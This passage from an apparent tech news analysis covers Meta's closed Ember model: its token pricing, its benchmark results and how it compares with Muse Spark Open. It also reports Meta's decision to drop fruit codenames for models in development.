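Ember has the same low token prices as Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 per million for input and $0.50 for output, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. This is partly because Ember produces about a third as many tokens. Meta also charges very little for cached input, the material an agent resends at each step, which makes up most of the cost of long tasks.

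Its main weakness is factual knowledge. On a factual test, it answered 21% of the questions correctly, the lowest share among the similarly capable models that Artificial Analysis compared it with. It declined to answer 64%, which is usually better for a user than a confident wrong answer. Ember also matched Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of office work, with 68.1%.

Less than four weeks after releasing Muse Spark Open, its best open model, Meta was selling Ember, a closed model available only through its API and Muse Code. Ember probably scores at least four points higher than Muse Spark Open, and its input tokens cost less than a tenth of what hosting companies charged for the open model in October. Muse Spark Open still has advantages for people who need to run a model on their own machines or retrain it. It is also cheap compared with other large open models.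 Aleinikov puts it at $0.84 per task on the older index, against about $2 for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The April report was therefore right about the largest models, but size doesn't explain which models Meta opens. Meta kept Ember closed, though its price suggests that it is fairly small, and released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. By then Meta already had better models to sell, which is a better guide than size to which weights it will publish.

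### Why Meta stopped using fruit names

In early November Business Insider reported that Meta had decided to stop naming its models in development after fruit. According to IT之家, an unnamed person told the publication that the decision was mainly about branding, because names like Avocado didn't suit the company's ambitions in AI. The site contrasted them with grander recent names, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra. Other companies had also used food names. OpenAI had reportedly called one model Garlic, and Google had named an image generator Nano Banana.

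The decision affects only internal codenames. Meta had never sold anything called Avocado or Mango, but it posted pictures of watermelons to promote the Wonder release, so by October the names were no longer much of a secret. Zuckerberg and Wang discussed them that month on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* and confirmed some of the fruit names, according to 凤凰网科技. The article doesn't specify which ones, but it lists Avocado as the codename for Muse Spark and Mango as the codename for the image and video models.

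On the podcast they gave a less serious reason for the change, saying Meta had run out of fruit. IT之家 attributes this remark to Zuckerberg, who added that the company needed a new naming scheme. In its account, Wang replied that the only fruit bigger than a watermelon was probably the durian, and that nobody would want to name a model after that. 凤凰网科技 attributes both remarks to Wang. IT之家's version is more convincing because it quotes the two men separately, while 凤凰网科技 briefly paraphrases the exchange.
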